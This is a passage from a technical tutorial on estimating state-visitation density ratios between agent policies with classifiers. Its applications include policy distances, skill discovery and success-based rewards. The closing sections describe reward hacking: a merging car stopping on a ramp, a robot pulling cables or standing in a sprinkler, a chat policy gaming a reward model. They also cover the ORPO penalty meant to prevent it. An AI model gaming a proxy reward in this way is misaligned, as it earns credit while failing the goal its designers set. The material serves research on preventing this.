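where p₁, p₂ and so on are artificial distributions between the two real ones. To create them, it pairs random target states x₀ with random reference states xₘ and computes √(1 − α²) x₀ + αxₘ, with α rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. A separate classifier then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours.

In the one-coordinate example, every mixture is a Gaussian with variance 1, and we can choose the values of α so that the means are 10, 9, 8, ..., 0. Neighbouring distributions have a KL divergence of half a nat. Even the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, so many states fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and these states determine the slope. The log ratio is x − 9.5 for the first pair and x − 8.5 for the second. The ten log ratios add up to 10x − 50, which is the log ratio between the first and last distributions.

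In the one-parameter experiment, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. It also worked on a 320-dimensional problem with a gap of 80 nats. However, errors accumulate along the chain, and each classifier must score states unlike those it was trained on. In the Gaussian example, the last classifier is trained on positions around 0 and 1 but must also score position 10. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments, though they thought it needed more analysis. Mixing is also awkward for camera images, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure that neither policy would record.

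Several methods have since improved on telescoping. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses one multi-class classifier in place of the separate two-way ones. Other work makes the steps infinitely small, so that the sum of log ratios becomes an integral:

log p(x)/q(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log pₜ(x) dt.

Here pₜ moves from q at t = 0 to p at t = 1, and a neural network learns the rate of change inside the integral. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, made this network much faster to train by splitting the path into simpler paths, each tied to one data point, whose rate of change is given by a formula. On images of handwritten digits, a training step took 58 milliseconds instead of 347, with a slightly better fit. They also proved an error bound that shrinks with more samples and more steps in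 the integral.

The choice of path matters when a network has to learn the rate of change, although in theory it should not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, therefore fit the path to the data, choosing one along which the rate of change varies little from state to state. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) builds a path to each of the two distributions from a shared starting distribution, instead of a direct path between them.

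Speed matters if the classifier has to score every state while a robot is moving. Earlier continuous methods run the network many times per state to compute the integral. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the part of the integral that depends on t in advance, so it runs the network only once per state. This was up to 68 times faster than methods that needed 75 runs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, tested their method on synthetic data and standard datasets, so it is unclear how much either method would help with states visited by agents.

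No bridge helps if the reference policy never visits a state that the target policy visits, because the ratio there is infinite. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) warns against treating this as a case of high variance. Capping large ratios makes the estimates more stable but doesn't recover the missing information. It is better to report a bound. If none of 10,000 independent reference states falls in a region chosen beforehand, we can be 95% confident that the reference policy spends less than about 0.03% of its time there. If the target policy spends 5% of its time in the region, the ratio is at least about 170, which is enough to flag the region.

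### States that neither policy visited

Where p and q are both zero, the formula for the score gives 0/0. The training loss has no term for such a state, so the score depends on how the classifier extrapolates. Suppose the server room is at the east end of the building and a logistic regression on position gives higher scores further east. If a new wing opens beyond the server room, its rooms will score higher than the server room, although neither policy has visited them. A neural network could give the new wing a score of 0.02, then 0.97 after retraining from a different random start.

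A threshold chosen to limit false alarms does not protect against errors on unfamiliar states, because the limit applies only to states like those in the reference runs. A separate check can test whether the training data contain similar states by estimating the density of both policies' pooled states. Graves and colleagues did this for recorded driving with a classifier that compares real data with uniformly drawn points. Where the density is very low, the system should return "unknown" instead of a score.

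A cruder remedy is to add the same number of uniformly drawn points to both classes. With a small amount εu of this background, the best score becomes

D = (p + εu) / (p + q + 2εu),

which is 0.5 where neither policy goes. The background also weakens genuine signals at rare states. If it adds 0.01 to both frequencies in the server room, the ratio there falls from 0.05/0.005 = 10 to 0.06/0.015 = 4.

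### Overconfident scores

A classifier is overconfident if its scores are more extreme than the actual frequencies. Suppose it gives some held-out states a score of 0.99, but only 90% of them come from the target policy. The score is only 0.09 too high, but it implies a ratio of 99 when the true ratio is 9. A flexible network easily becomes overconfident because it can reduce its training loss by fitting noise in the sample. In their survey, Chen and colleagues therefore advise checking calibration separately before using a classifier's output as a ratio.

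The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T. We choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out states. In this example, a T of 2.09 reduces the log-odds of a 0.99 score from 4.60 to 2.20, which corresponds to a score of 0.90. Because T is a single number, it takes little data to fit, but it can't correct scores that are too high in one range and too low in another. Binning can correct such errors by grouping held-out states with similar scores and replacing each score with the target policy's share of the group. Isotonic regression is a more flexible version that finds the groups from the data and ensures that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises.

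Like the correction for base rates, temperature scaling doesn't improve the trade-off between coverage and false alarms. Calibration doesn't make a classifier informative, either, since a classifier that gives every state a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced data.

High ratios are hard to calibrate because the evidence comes from the few reference states in the group. At a true ratio of 1,000, a balanced held-out set has about five reference states for every 5,000 target states, and a count of five typically varies by about 45%. With the two Gaussians, the held-out states would separate as cleanly as the training states, so there would be no mistakes to learn from, and the held-out loss would keep falling as the scores became more extreme.

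### Correlated states within a run

Mahato and Ren's warning against splitting a run between training and test data also applies when comparing policies. Suppose we have 20 runs of 1,000 steps from each policy and set aside a random fifth of the states for testing. For 96% of the test states, at least one of the two neighbouring steps is in the training data. This leak inflates test accuracy and can make an overconfident classifier look well calibrated, since the classifier will be right about states in the calibration set that are near-copies of training states.

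The remedy is to keep each run whole and put all runs from the same starting position in the same set, whether training, calibration or testing. If there are few runs, we can rotate which ones we hold out and average the results.

We can test a procedure for this leak with runs from a single policy. We label half of the runs 1 and the other half 0, then train and test as usual. Both halves come from the same policy, so accuracy on the test states should be about 50%. If we split the states at random into training and test sets, accuracy can be far higher.

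Correlation also reduces the amount of information in the data. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.98 that fades geometrically with distance, about 99 recorded states estimate an average only as precisely as one independent state. The 10,000 reference states in the earlier bound would then be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the lower limit on the ratio would fall from 170 to less than 2. A few hundred short runs from varied starting points therefore usually provide more information than a few very long ones.

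### Cues that identify the recording

Holding out whole runs doesn't help if every run of one policy carries the same irrelevant mark, like the timestamp mentioned earlier. The test runs carry the mark too, so test accuracy will be excellent. Other marks are harder to spot, such as shadows changed by a simulator update, a different camera exposure, or sensor readings rescaled separately for each policy.

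If a cue c is unrelated to the rest of the state under each policy, the classifier learns the product

p(s)/q(s) × p(c)/q(c).

If a certain shade of shadow is 1,000 times more common in the target recordings, the lobby will appear to have a ratio of 670 instead of its true ratio of 0.67. A cue that always identifies the recording leaves no overlap between the two classes, which brings back the density chasm even if the policies behave identically.

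The best way to keep recording differences from distorting the ratio is to record both policies with the same software and settings, alternating between the policies. If the recordings already exist, we can drop suspicious fields and see whether the classifier's accuracy collapses. A stronger check is to record the reference policy under both set-ups and train a classifier to tell the two sets of runs apart. Since the policy is the same, any difference it finds comes from the recording.

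Some fields, such as a step counter, are harder to judge. If the target policy often crashes the robot early, its runs are short, and the counter carries information about behaviour. But the counter would also let the classifier distinguish two identical policies if someone had stopped one set of recordings after 200 steps and the other after 500.

### Policies that change after training

A density ratio is specific to two policies and one environment. Suppose the developers retrain the target policy and its share of time in the storeroom drops from 0.10 to 0.02. The true ratio falls from 4 to 0.8 and the correct score from 0.80 to 0.44, but the old classifier still gives 0.80. Repeating the calibration check on fresh runs will expose the error. We can retrain the classifier with the existing recordings of the unchanged policy if the new recordings use the same set-up. Otherwise the old and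 new runs may differ in the kind of cue just described.

The problem is constant in adversarial imitation learning, where a policy learns to move like an expert and a classifier's score serves as its reward. The policy changes with every update, and the classifier has to follow. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, describe two consequences. The same movement can earn different rewards at different times because the boundary between the classes keeps shifting. And if the classifier separates the classes perfectly, all the policy's movements get nearly the same low score, which gives it no direction in which to improve. (An undertrained classifier causes trouble of its own when a policy trains against it.)

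Their remedy is to learn the reward before the policy starts training, from expert recordings with varying amounts of added noise. The noise spreads the data out, so the reward changes smoothly even some way from the expert's movements. The resulting motions were about as good as those from a leading adversarial method. This reward can't go out of date when the policy changes, but it measures closeness to the expert's data rather than how much more often one policy visits a state than another.

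### When the target policy cannot be run

Classifiers and the bridging methods both need states from both policies, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) points out. When the target policy is too dangerous or expensive to run, the reference policy's runs can still be informative if we know how likely the target policy would have been to take the recorded actions.

The direct approach is to divide the target policy's probability of each action by the reference policy's, then weight the whole run by the product of these ratios. In long runs, the products vary so much that a few runs get almost all the weight. If the average squared ratio is 1.1 at each step and the steps are independent, the average squared product after 200 steps is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

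Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product by using the flow of visits between states. Apart from visits at the start of a run, every visit to a state follows a visit to some other state or the same one. The target policy's visitation distribution therefore satisfies

d(s′) = (1 − γ)d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s)T(s′|s),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states and T(s′|s) is the chance that the target policy's next state is s′. We can write d(s) as w(s)q(s), where w is the unknown density ratio. The recorded steps, weighted by w and by the ratio of action probabilities, must then deliver the right number of visits to every state.

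The two rooms from the first section illustrate this. Suppose the reference policy steps left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the target policy does the reverse. Both start at the doorway, so w is 1 there. A recorded step to the right gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a step to the left gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Inside the rooms the policies act identically, so these weights stay the same. The ratio is therefore 4 in the right-hand room and 0.25 in the left-hand room, and we can calculate both values without running the target policy.

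In large state spaces we can't balance the flow state by state. Liu and colleagues instead train a model of w against a second function, which gives the most weight to the states where the flow is most out of balance. They assume that the reference policy visits every state, that both policies' action probabilities are known, and that the flow equation has only one solution. The second function must also be flexible enough to represent the imbalances that matter.

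*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns to products of action ratios but averages them by state. For each visit to a state, it multiplies the action ratios up to that point in the run and discounts the product by γᵗ. It then estimates the density ratio by averaging these values over all visits to the state and multiplying by (1 − γ) and the mean run length. In continuous spaces, a regression model replaces the averages. The method assumes that the reference policy visits every state the target policy visits and that runs have a finite average length. It also needs both policies' action probabilities. In simulated control tasks, it was at least as accurate as the leading alternatives and sometimes far more accurate, but it needed retuning for each discount factor. Its output differs from the p/q used here because it compares the target's discounted distribution with the reference's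 undiscounted one, whereas p and q are weighted the same way.

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), the most recent of these methods, solves the flow equation iteratively, starting with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each round weights the recorded steps by the current ratio, draws the next action from the target policy, mixes in the starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result. With exact fitting, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the truth by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the divergence to 1% of its initial value takes at most about 460 rounds.

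This method doesn't need the reference policy's action probabilities, and it doesn't train a second function. It assumes that the reference data cover the target policy's starting states and actions, and everything the target policy could reach in one step from the recorded data. The model must be able to at least approximate the true ratio, and that ratio must be positive throughout the data. The method estimates a ratio for each state-action pair, and averaging these ratios over the reference policy's actions in a state gives the ratio for that state.

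All three methods are weakest at the states we most want to find, because they rely on the reference policy having visited them. Of 10,000 reference states in the delivery robot's building, about 50 would be in the server room, perhaps from only five separate visits. If the reference policy had never entered the room, reweighting its runs could not show what the target policy does there. To handle this, van der Laan and Kallus train an additional classifier to recognise state-action pairs outside the data, and count the target policy's visits only up to the first such pair. If the counted visits add up to 0.7, the target policy spends the other 30% of its discounted time from that pair onward, and someone would have to run or simulate the policy to find out where.

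## Telling trained agents apart by the states they visit

Developers usually save copies of a policy at intervals during training, and the average reward doesn't show which copies behave alike. Kanervisto and colleagues wanted to measure the distance between policies regardless of the algorithm that trained them. Earlier groups had trained state classifiers as part of a particular training method, so their classifiers couldn't compare policies trained in other ways. Kanervisto and colleagues adapted the idea to compare policies after training, and used it as a baseline for their own method.

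### From classifiers to a distance

For each policy i, a classifier Dᵢ learns to tell that policy's states from the pooled states of all the others. Training maximises

Lᵢ = mean of log Dᵢ(s) over policy i's states + mean of log(1 − Dᵢ(s)) over the other policies' states,

which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed and equal weight on the two classes. The odds then give a ratio rᵢ(s), which is high where policy i goes more often than the others do on average. The distance between policies i and j is

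d(i, j) = mean of 1/rᵢ over policy j's states + mean of 1/rⱼ over policy i's states.

If policy j spends time in states that policy i rarely visits, 1/rᵢ is large in those states, which increases the distance. Adding the terms for both directions makes the distance symmetric.

Kanervisto and colleagues compared 100 policies at a time, so this design needs 100 classifiers instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs.

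Because rᵢ compares policy i with all the other policies pooled together, it doesn't directly measure how policy i differs from policy j. Suppose that only two of 100 policies ever enter some region, policy i for 10% of its time and policy j for 2%. Both ratios are high there (rᵢ = 495 and rⱼ = 19.8), so the region looks characteristic of both policies. Dividing rᵢ by rⱼ gives 25, although policy i spends only 5 times as much of its time there as policy j. With equally many states from each of N policies, policy i's share of all the visits to a state is rᵢ/(N − 1 + rᵢ). The shares here are 0.833 and 0.167, and dividing them gives the correct ratio of 5. The pairwise ratio can therefore be computed without training a classifier for the pair, though errors in the classifiers for i and j both affect it.

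In the delivery robot's building, with two policies, the distance is 1.23 + 1.75 = 2.98. Two identical policies would have a distance of 2 rather than 0. Nearly half of the excess over 2 comes from the server room, so the distance is sensitive to rare but distinctive states and to errors in their scores. The network limits the log-odds to between −10 and 10, so 1/r can reach about 22,000. If 1% of policy j's states are at that limit, they add 220 to the distance.

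### Other ways to compare visited states

Kanervisto and colleagues' own method comes from speaker recognition. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the pooled states of all the policies, then shift the centre of each Gaussian toward the states of one policy. The new centre of component k is

αₖ × (mean of the policy's states in component k) + (1 − αₖ) × (old centre), with αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + 16),

where nₖ is the number of the policy's states that belong to the component. With 16 states the centre moves halfway, and with none it stays put. The list of shifted centres is the *policy supervector*. The distance between two supervectors adds up the squared gaps between matching centres, scaled by each component's spread and weight.

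Another baseline fits a single Gaussian to each policy's states. This is fast, but if a policy divides its time between two distant rooms, the Gaussian is centred somewhere between them, where the policy may never go. The third baseline is the binning described earlier, with the distance defined as half the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the two policies' visit frequencies.

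These distances can disagree even with unlimited data. For the delivery robot, binning by region gives a distance of 0.20, with half of that coming from the lobby, the most visited region, and 11% from the server room. A supervector with one component per region could give a distance of zero, because the method adapts only the centres, and the two policies differ in how often they enter each room, not in where they stand once inside. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could adapt the weights as well, which would fix this. They used 64 components, and such a fine division would pick up some of the difference.

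### The tests

The experiments used five standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The size of a state ranges from 3 numbers for the pendulum to 24 for the walker.

For each problem, Kanervisto and colleagues trained three agents and saved 100 versions of each. They collected rollouts from every version, computed the distance between every pair of an agent's versions, and repeated both steps three times. They tested whether a method separates different policies by correlating its distances with the differences in average reward. They tested its stability by measuring how much the distances changed between the three repetitions.

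Neither test is conclusive by itself. Two policies can earn the same reward in different ways, so a good distance shouldn't correlate perfectly with reward. A method that gave every pair of policies the same distance would be perfectly stable but couldn't tell them apart. Saved versions of one agent are also fairly easy to distinguish, because an agent that has just started learning falls over in places a trained one never visits.

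In general terms, Kanervisto and colleagues rate both the classifier and the supervector as able to describe complicated distributions with little computation. They say the single Gaussian also needs little computation but has low expressive power. Another baseline encodes whole runs with a recurrent network, so it can capture the order of states, which the other methods ignore. It took about ten times as long to train as the classifiers, including four days for the walker alone.

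The supervector distances became more stable with more rollouts and more components, and Kanervisto and colleagues suggest starting with 100 rollouts per policy and 64 components. But more components didn't always separate policies better. In the spacecraft problem, they divided the average distance between all policies by the average distance between policies that earned different rewards, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio was twice as high with 64 components as with one or two. One or two components can therefore be enough to separate policies, at least when the policies differ as much as a crashing agent and a landing one.

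Supervectors also gave sensible results where the rough answer was known. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, limits how much each update can change action probabilities. Kanervisto and colleagues added up the distances between 50 successive versions of an agent. In the spacecraft problem, the total rose from 4.5 with a very tight limit to 22.9 with a very loose one, and reached 29.4 for an algorithm with no limit. In a second experiment, one policy learned to copy another from ten recorded runs. As its reward rose, its distance to the original tended to fall, with an average correlation of −0.47.

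The main comparison leaves out action-based distances because of the problems covered in the first section. These distances also require both policies to choose from the same set of actions. A robot that sets motor forces and one that picks from preset moves have no actions in common, but both can enter the storeroom, so the states they visit can still be compared.

### When policies share their states

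The states that two policies visit do little to tell them apart if both visit the same states and differ only in how they act there. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, studied how to identify which policy produced a run when the runs are unlabelled. They found that public recordings of simulated robots were not a demanding test, because beginner, intermediate and expert policies often visit separate regions of the state space. Several methods could identify the policy from those regions without learning how it chose its actions.

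They therefore built harder tests from longer runs of a one-legged hopping robot, in which the test runs covered different states from the training runs. On the smallest dataset, all four methods identified the policy every time. With 20 times as much data and weaker cues from states, three methods that summarise the history of a run fell to 76%, 62% and 50%. The fourth, which fits a function from states to actions for each run, stayed at 100%. These are averages over only two random seeds. None of the four methods is a state classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about state classifiers. On chess games, the function-fitting method scored 50%, while the best alternative scored 70%.

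Formula One drivers all cover the same track, so a state classifier would have to rely on small differences in speed or racing line. The most accurate method, function fitting, identified the right driver only 19% of the time, and the other methods were right 7% to 15% of the time. For policies like these, state-action pairs are a better input than states, and low accuracy on states alone doesn't show that the policies are the same.

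### Rewarding skills that a classifier can recognise

A classifier can also help create policies that visit different states. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained an agent to develop a set of distinct *skills* with no task reward. A skill is the agent's policy when it receives a particular number z as an extra input. At the start of each episode the agent gets a random z, and a classifier tries to guess z from each state along the way. The agent's reward in state s is

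log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the classifier's probability for the true skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill at random. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the state gives no clue (q = 0.1), and it reaches its maximum of 2.30 if the state gives the skill away completely. For an ideal classifier, the reward is the log of a density ratio: how often this skill visits the state, divided by the average over all ten skills.

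Eysenbach and colleagues used states rather than actions to tell agents apart because an outside observer can't see an action that doesn't affect the environment. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup and the cup doesn't move, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping.

The agent discovered running, flipping and hopping in simulated robots. Some of its skills solved the benchmark tasks, though it had never received those tasks' rewards. Skills can start out alike and diverge later. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. It is hard to identify the skill from states in the hallway, but the agent learned to walk through it because the skills could separate in the room and get more reward there. Classifying every state gives the agent more feedback than an earlier method, which classified only the last state of each episode.

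Skills that a classifier can tell apart can still look alike to a person, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose one skill stands still at one spot and another stands still a metre away. If the classifier can always tell them apart, both already earn the maximum reward, and moving 50 metres apart would earn nothing more. To counter this, Eysenbach and colleagues also rewarded random actions, since a skill that moves erratically needs more room to stay recognisable. The problem still appears in later work. *SCALAR* (2026) describes skills that differ only subtly once the classifier separates them perfectly, and *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports a preference for static skills that cover little ground.

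A density ratio does not account for how far apart two states are, so a very high score can come from a difference too small to matter. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes newer methods that instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In the example, this distance grows from 1 metre to 50.

### Successful and failed runs

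A robot that gets a reward only on finishing a task has trouble learning which of its many steps helped. Tsao and colleagues addressed this with the classifier described earlier, which tells steps of successful episodes from steps of failed ones. Their method, *success visitation matching*, gives the robot a reward at every step:

reward = outcome + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻)).

The outcome is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The ratio w⁺/w⁻ compares how often a state-action pair occurs in successful and in failed episodes, and the classifier's log-odds estimate its logarithm. The clip keeps this logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0.05, a pair four times as common in successful episodes gets a bonus of about 0.07. The method adds each new episode to the successes or the failures and keeps updating the classifier during training.

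Extra rewards can teach an agent to collect them instead of doing the task. Tsao and colleagues proved that this can't happen with an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. The proof counts visits separately for each time step. Once the robot can no longer finish in time, no successful episode can contain its state at that step, so the log ratio is as low as possible and the robot gets −λβ at every remaining step. A route that can still succeed gives at least −λβ per step, plus 1 for finishing, so it is always better.

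The proof also assigns the lowest reward to pairs that no episode contains, but a trained classifier might not. Another problem is that a reckless throw gets the highest bonus if it lands in the right place once by chance and nobody has seen it fail.

The method worked well in experiments despite these gaps. Tsao and colleagues started with robot policies trained on demonstrations. On 16 tasks across three simulated kitchens, these policies initially succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. The new reward raised average success above 80% in every kitchen with both training algorithms tested. On three other simulated tasks, success reached about 90% with the new reward, while the other reward schemes brought no improvement. The new reward also improved π₀, a large general-purpose robot model, on four tasks where it had succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The model reached 90% success in about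 half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone.

On a physical arm, the policy exceeded 80% on all three tasks: moving a toy corn cob into a pot, opening a drawer, and covering a knife with a cloth. With only the outcome reward, it failed to improve on the first two. Each point on the learning curves averages 20 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between learning and not learning is clear.

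The continual sorting into successes and failures brought no extra benefit in one setting, where the robot learned two simple tasks from scratch with 200 demonstrations. Success visitation matching did no better there than a standard imitation method that compares the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations. Tsao and colleagues suggest that this was because the untrained robot always failed at first, so the two classifiers had nearly the same training data.

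Further tests changed one part of the method at a time. Mixing successful episodes into the failure class slowed learning, and larger shares slowed it more, so the contrast with failures matters. Using the score as the reward also beat the outcome reward, but the log-odds worked best overall. Sampling both classes equally raised average performance only slightly, but in one kitchen it was essential on three of the seven tasks.

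These results suggest that a single step often contains useful information about how an episode will end. The classifier's input leaves out the earlier steps and, in the main experiments, the time. Adding the time did not improve results on average, although the proof relies on it. In a task where the arm had to put a bowl on a plate, the learned reward was high when the arm approached the bowl and low when it moved toward an irrelevant drawer.

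However, the classifier also takes the action as input, so the experiments don't show how informative the state alone would be. An arm halfway between the bowl and the drawer could be heading for either. A modest signal may also be enough for training, which adds up small rewards over many steps. If a policy succeeds 2% of the time, a state-action pair that is four times as common in successful episodes as in failed ones leads to success only about 7.5% of the time. That increase can help a robot learn, but anyone who used the same score to predict that a single run would succeed would usually be wrong.

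## Penalising a policy for reaching states a trusted policy avoids

Success visitation matching uses a classifier to reward a robot for reaching states that successful runs visit. A similar classifier can penalise a policy for reaching states that a trusted policy avoids. The aim is to limit *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the training reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. The policy in training is now the target policy, and the trusted policy is the reference policy.

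### When the training reward stops tracking the goal

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some normal range of behaviour in mind. In one of their simulators, self-driving cars join a highway among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on the proxy stopped a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp never got through. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving would not have exposed the flaw in the proxy.

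Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so a mediocre policy that still beats the reference doesn't count.

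A high correlation is weak evidence about places the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose the delivery robot earns points for deliveries, with more in some regions than others. In the server room it also pulls out cables, which doesn't affect its training reward.

| Region | Target policy, p | Reference policy, q | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobby | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
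| Corridor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Office | 0.20 | 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| Storeroom | 0.10 | 0.025 | 3 | 3 |
| Server room | 0.05 | 0.005 | 4 | −4 |

The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.78 under the reference policy. They are opposites in the server room, but the reference policy spends only 0.5% of its time there. The target policy in the table raises the average proxy reward from 0.585 to 1.15 and the average true reward from 0.545 to 0.75. If the robot kept training on the proxy, it might learn to stay in the server room, which gives the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

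A reward model learned from data can also meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that r is at least 0.9 if the model's mean squared error on the reference policy's states and actions is at most 10% of the true reward's variance.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The damage from a flawed proxy depends on how far the target policy strays from the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the *chi-squared divergence*,

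χ² = Σ p²/q − 1,

where the sum runs over state-action pairs. It is also the average of p/q − 1 over the target policy's visits. Their bound is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Each gain is the target policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the rewards depend only on the state, as they do for the robot, the sum can run over states.

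To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and it has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy's visits to the target policy's changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain minus r times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

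For the robot, χ² is 0.75. The proxy gain is 0.68 and the subtracted term is 0.54, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17. The true gain is 0.24. If the correlation r were 0.5, the subtracted term would be 0.75, and the bound would no longer guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the highest value the bound can reach for a given χ² grows with r, despite the factor 1/r.

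The bound requires the reference policy to visit every state-action pair that the target policy visits. Otherwise q is zero somewhere that p isn't, and χ² is infinite. So even if the robot's best route goes through a room that the reference policy never enters, we can't use the bound to show that the route is an improvement.

Even when the condition holds, there may be no policy with a positive bound. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments where this happens even though a better policy exists. So the theory protects against doing worse than the reference policy but doesn't guarantee doing better. If the reference policy is nearly optimal, a target policy with a bound of at least zero will be nearly optimal too.

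No penalty on actions alone can give even this protection in every environment. In Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexample, the two policies differ only in one state, where the true reward is high. The reference policy leaves that state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the other policy leaves with twice that probability. Leaving is irreversible and leads to a state with high proxy reward and low true reward. With γ = 0.99, the chance of leaving rises from 1% to 2%, and a third of the discounted time in the good state moves to the bad one. As γ approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero, but the shift in discounted time doesn't. Any given action penalty therefore eventually becomes too small to outweigh the extra proxy reward.

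### ORPO step by step

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the part of the bound that training can change:

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty. For the robot, λ is 0.52. The reference policy scores 0.59 on this objective, the target policy in the table scores 0.70, and a policy that stays in the server room scores −3.38.

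The algorithm can't compute χ² exactly in a large environment, so it estimates the density ratio with a classifier. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current target policy and the reference policy, and record the same number of runs from each.
2. Train the classifier to tell the two sets of state-action pairs apart. Its log-odds d give the estimated density ratio, eᵈ.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging eᵈ − 1 over the target policy's pairs.
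4. Replace the reward at each of the target policy's recorded steps with the proxy reward minus λ(eᵈ − 1)/√χ².
5. Update the target policy on these new rewards with PPO, then start again with fresh runs.

The division by √χ² in step 4 comes from differentiating the square root in the objective. Where the target policy goes less often than the reference policy, eᵈ is below 1 and the penalty becomes a small bonus. A version that compares only states leaves the action out of the classifier's input.

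The exponential can produce very large numbers, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the cap, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But any cap weakens the theory at states that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. With a cap, a large enough proxy reward could still make visiting those states worthwhile.

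The order of the steps can also matter. When Laidlaw and colleagues updated the policy before the classifier, the results were slightly worse in most environments and much more variable in one.

### Chi-squared against KL

The KL divergence is the usual choice for keeping a language model close to an earlier version. To use it in ORPO, we replace the penalty in step 4 with λd. In the robot's building, the KL divergence is 0.19 and the χ² divergence is 0.75. The next table gives the penalty per step in each region as a multiple of λ.

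| Region | Density ratio | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobby | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.41 |
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | 1.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Storeroom | 4 | 3.46 | 1.39 |
| Server room | 10 | 10.39 | 2.30 |

A larger λ can make up for KL's smaller values, but it raises every penalty in the column. For KL to match chi-squared in the server room, λ has to be about 4.5 times as large. The office penalty is then 2.3 instead of 0.77, which discourages the robot from visiting a region where the proxy is perfectly reliable.

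The gap widens for rarer states. If the reference policy spent 0.05% of its time in the server room instead of 0.5%, and spent the other 0.45% in the lobby, the ratio would be 100. χ² would rise from 0.75 to about 5.2, and KL only from 0.19 to 0.31. The penalty per step in the server room would roughly quadruple to 43 with χ² and double to 4.6 with KL.

The chi-squared penalty is also more sensitive to classifier errors. If the log-odds are too high by 1, the estimated ratio is 2.7 times too large, while the KL penalty grows by only λ.

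### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in the traffic simulator and four other environments:

- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions.
- In the diabetes simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In the chat task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.
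- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The reference policies in the three simulators imitate sensible controllers, such as a standard model of human driving. In all five environments, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking.

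The next table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
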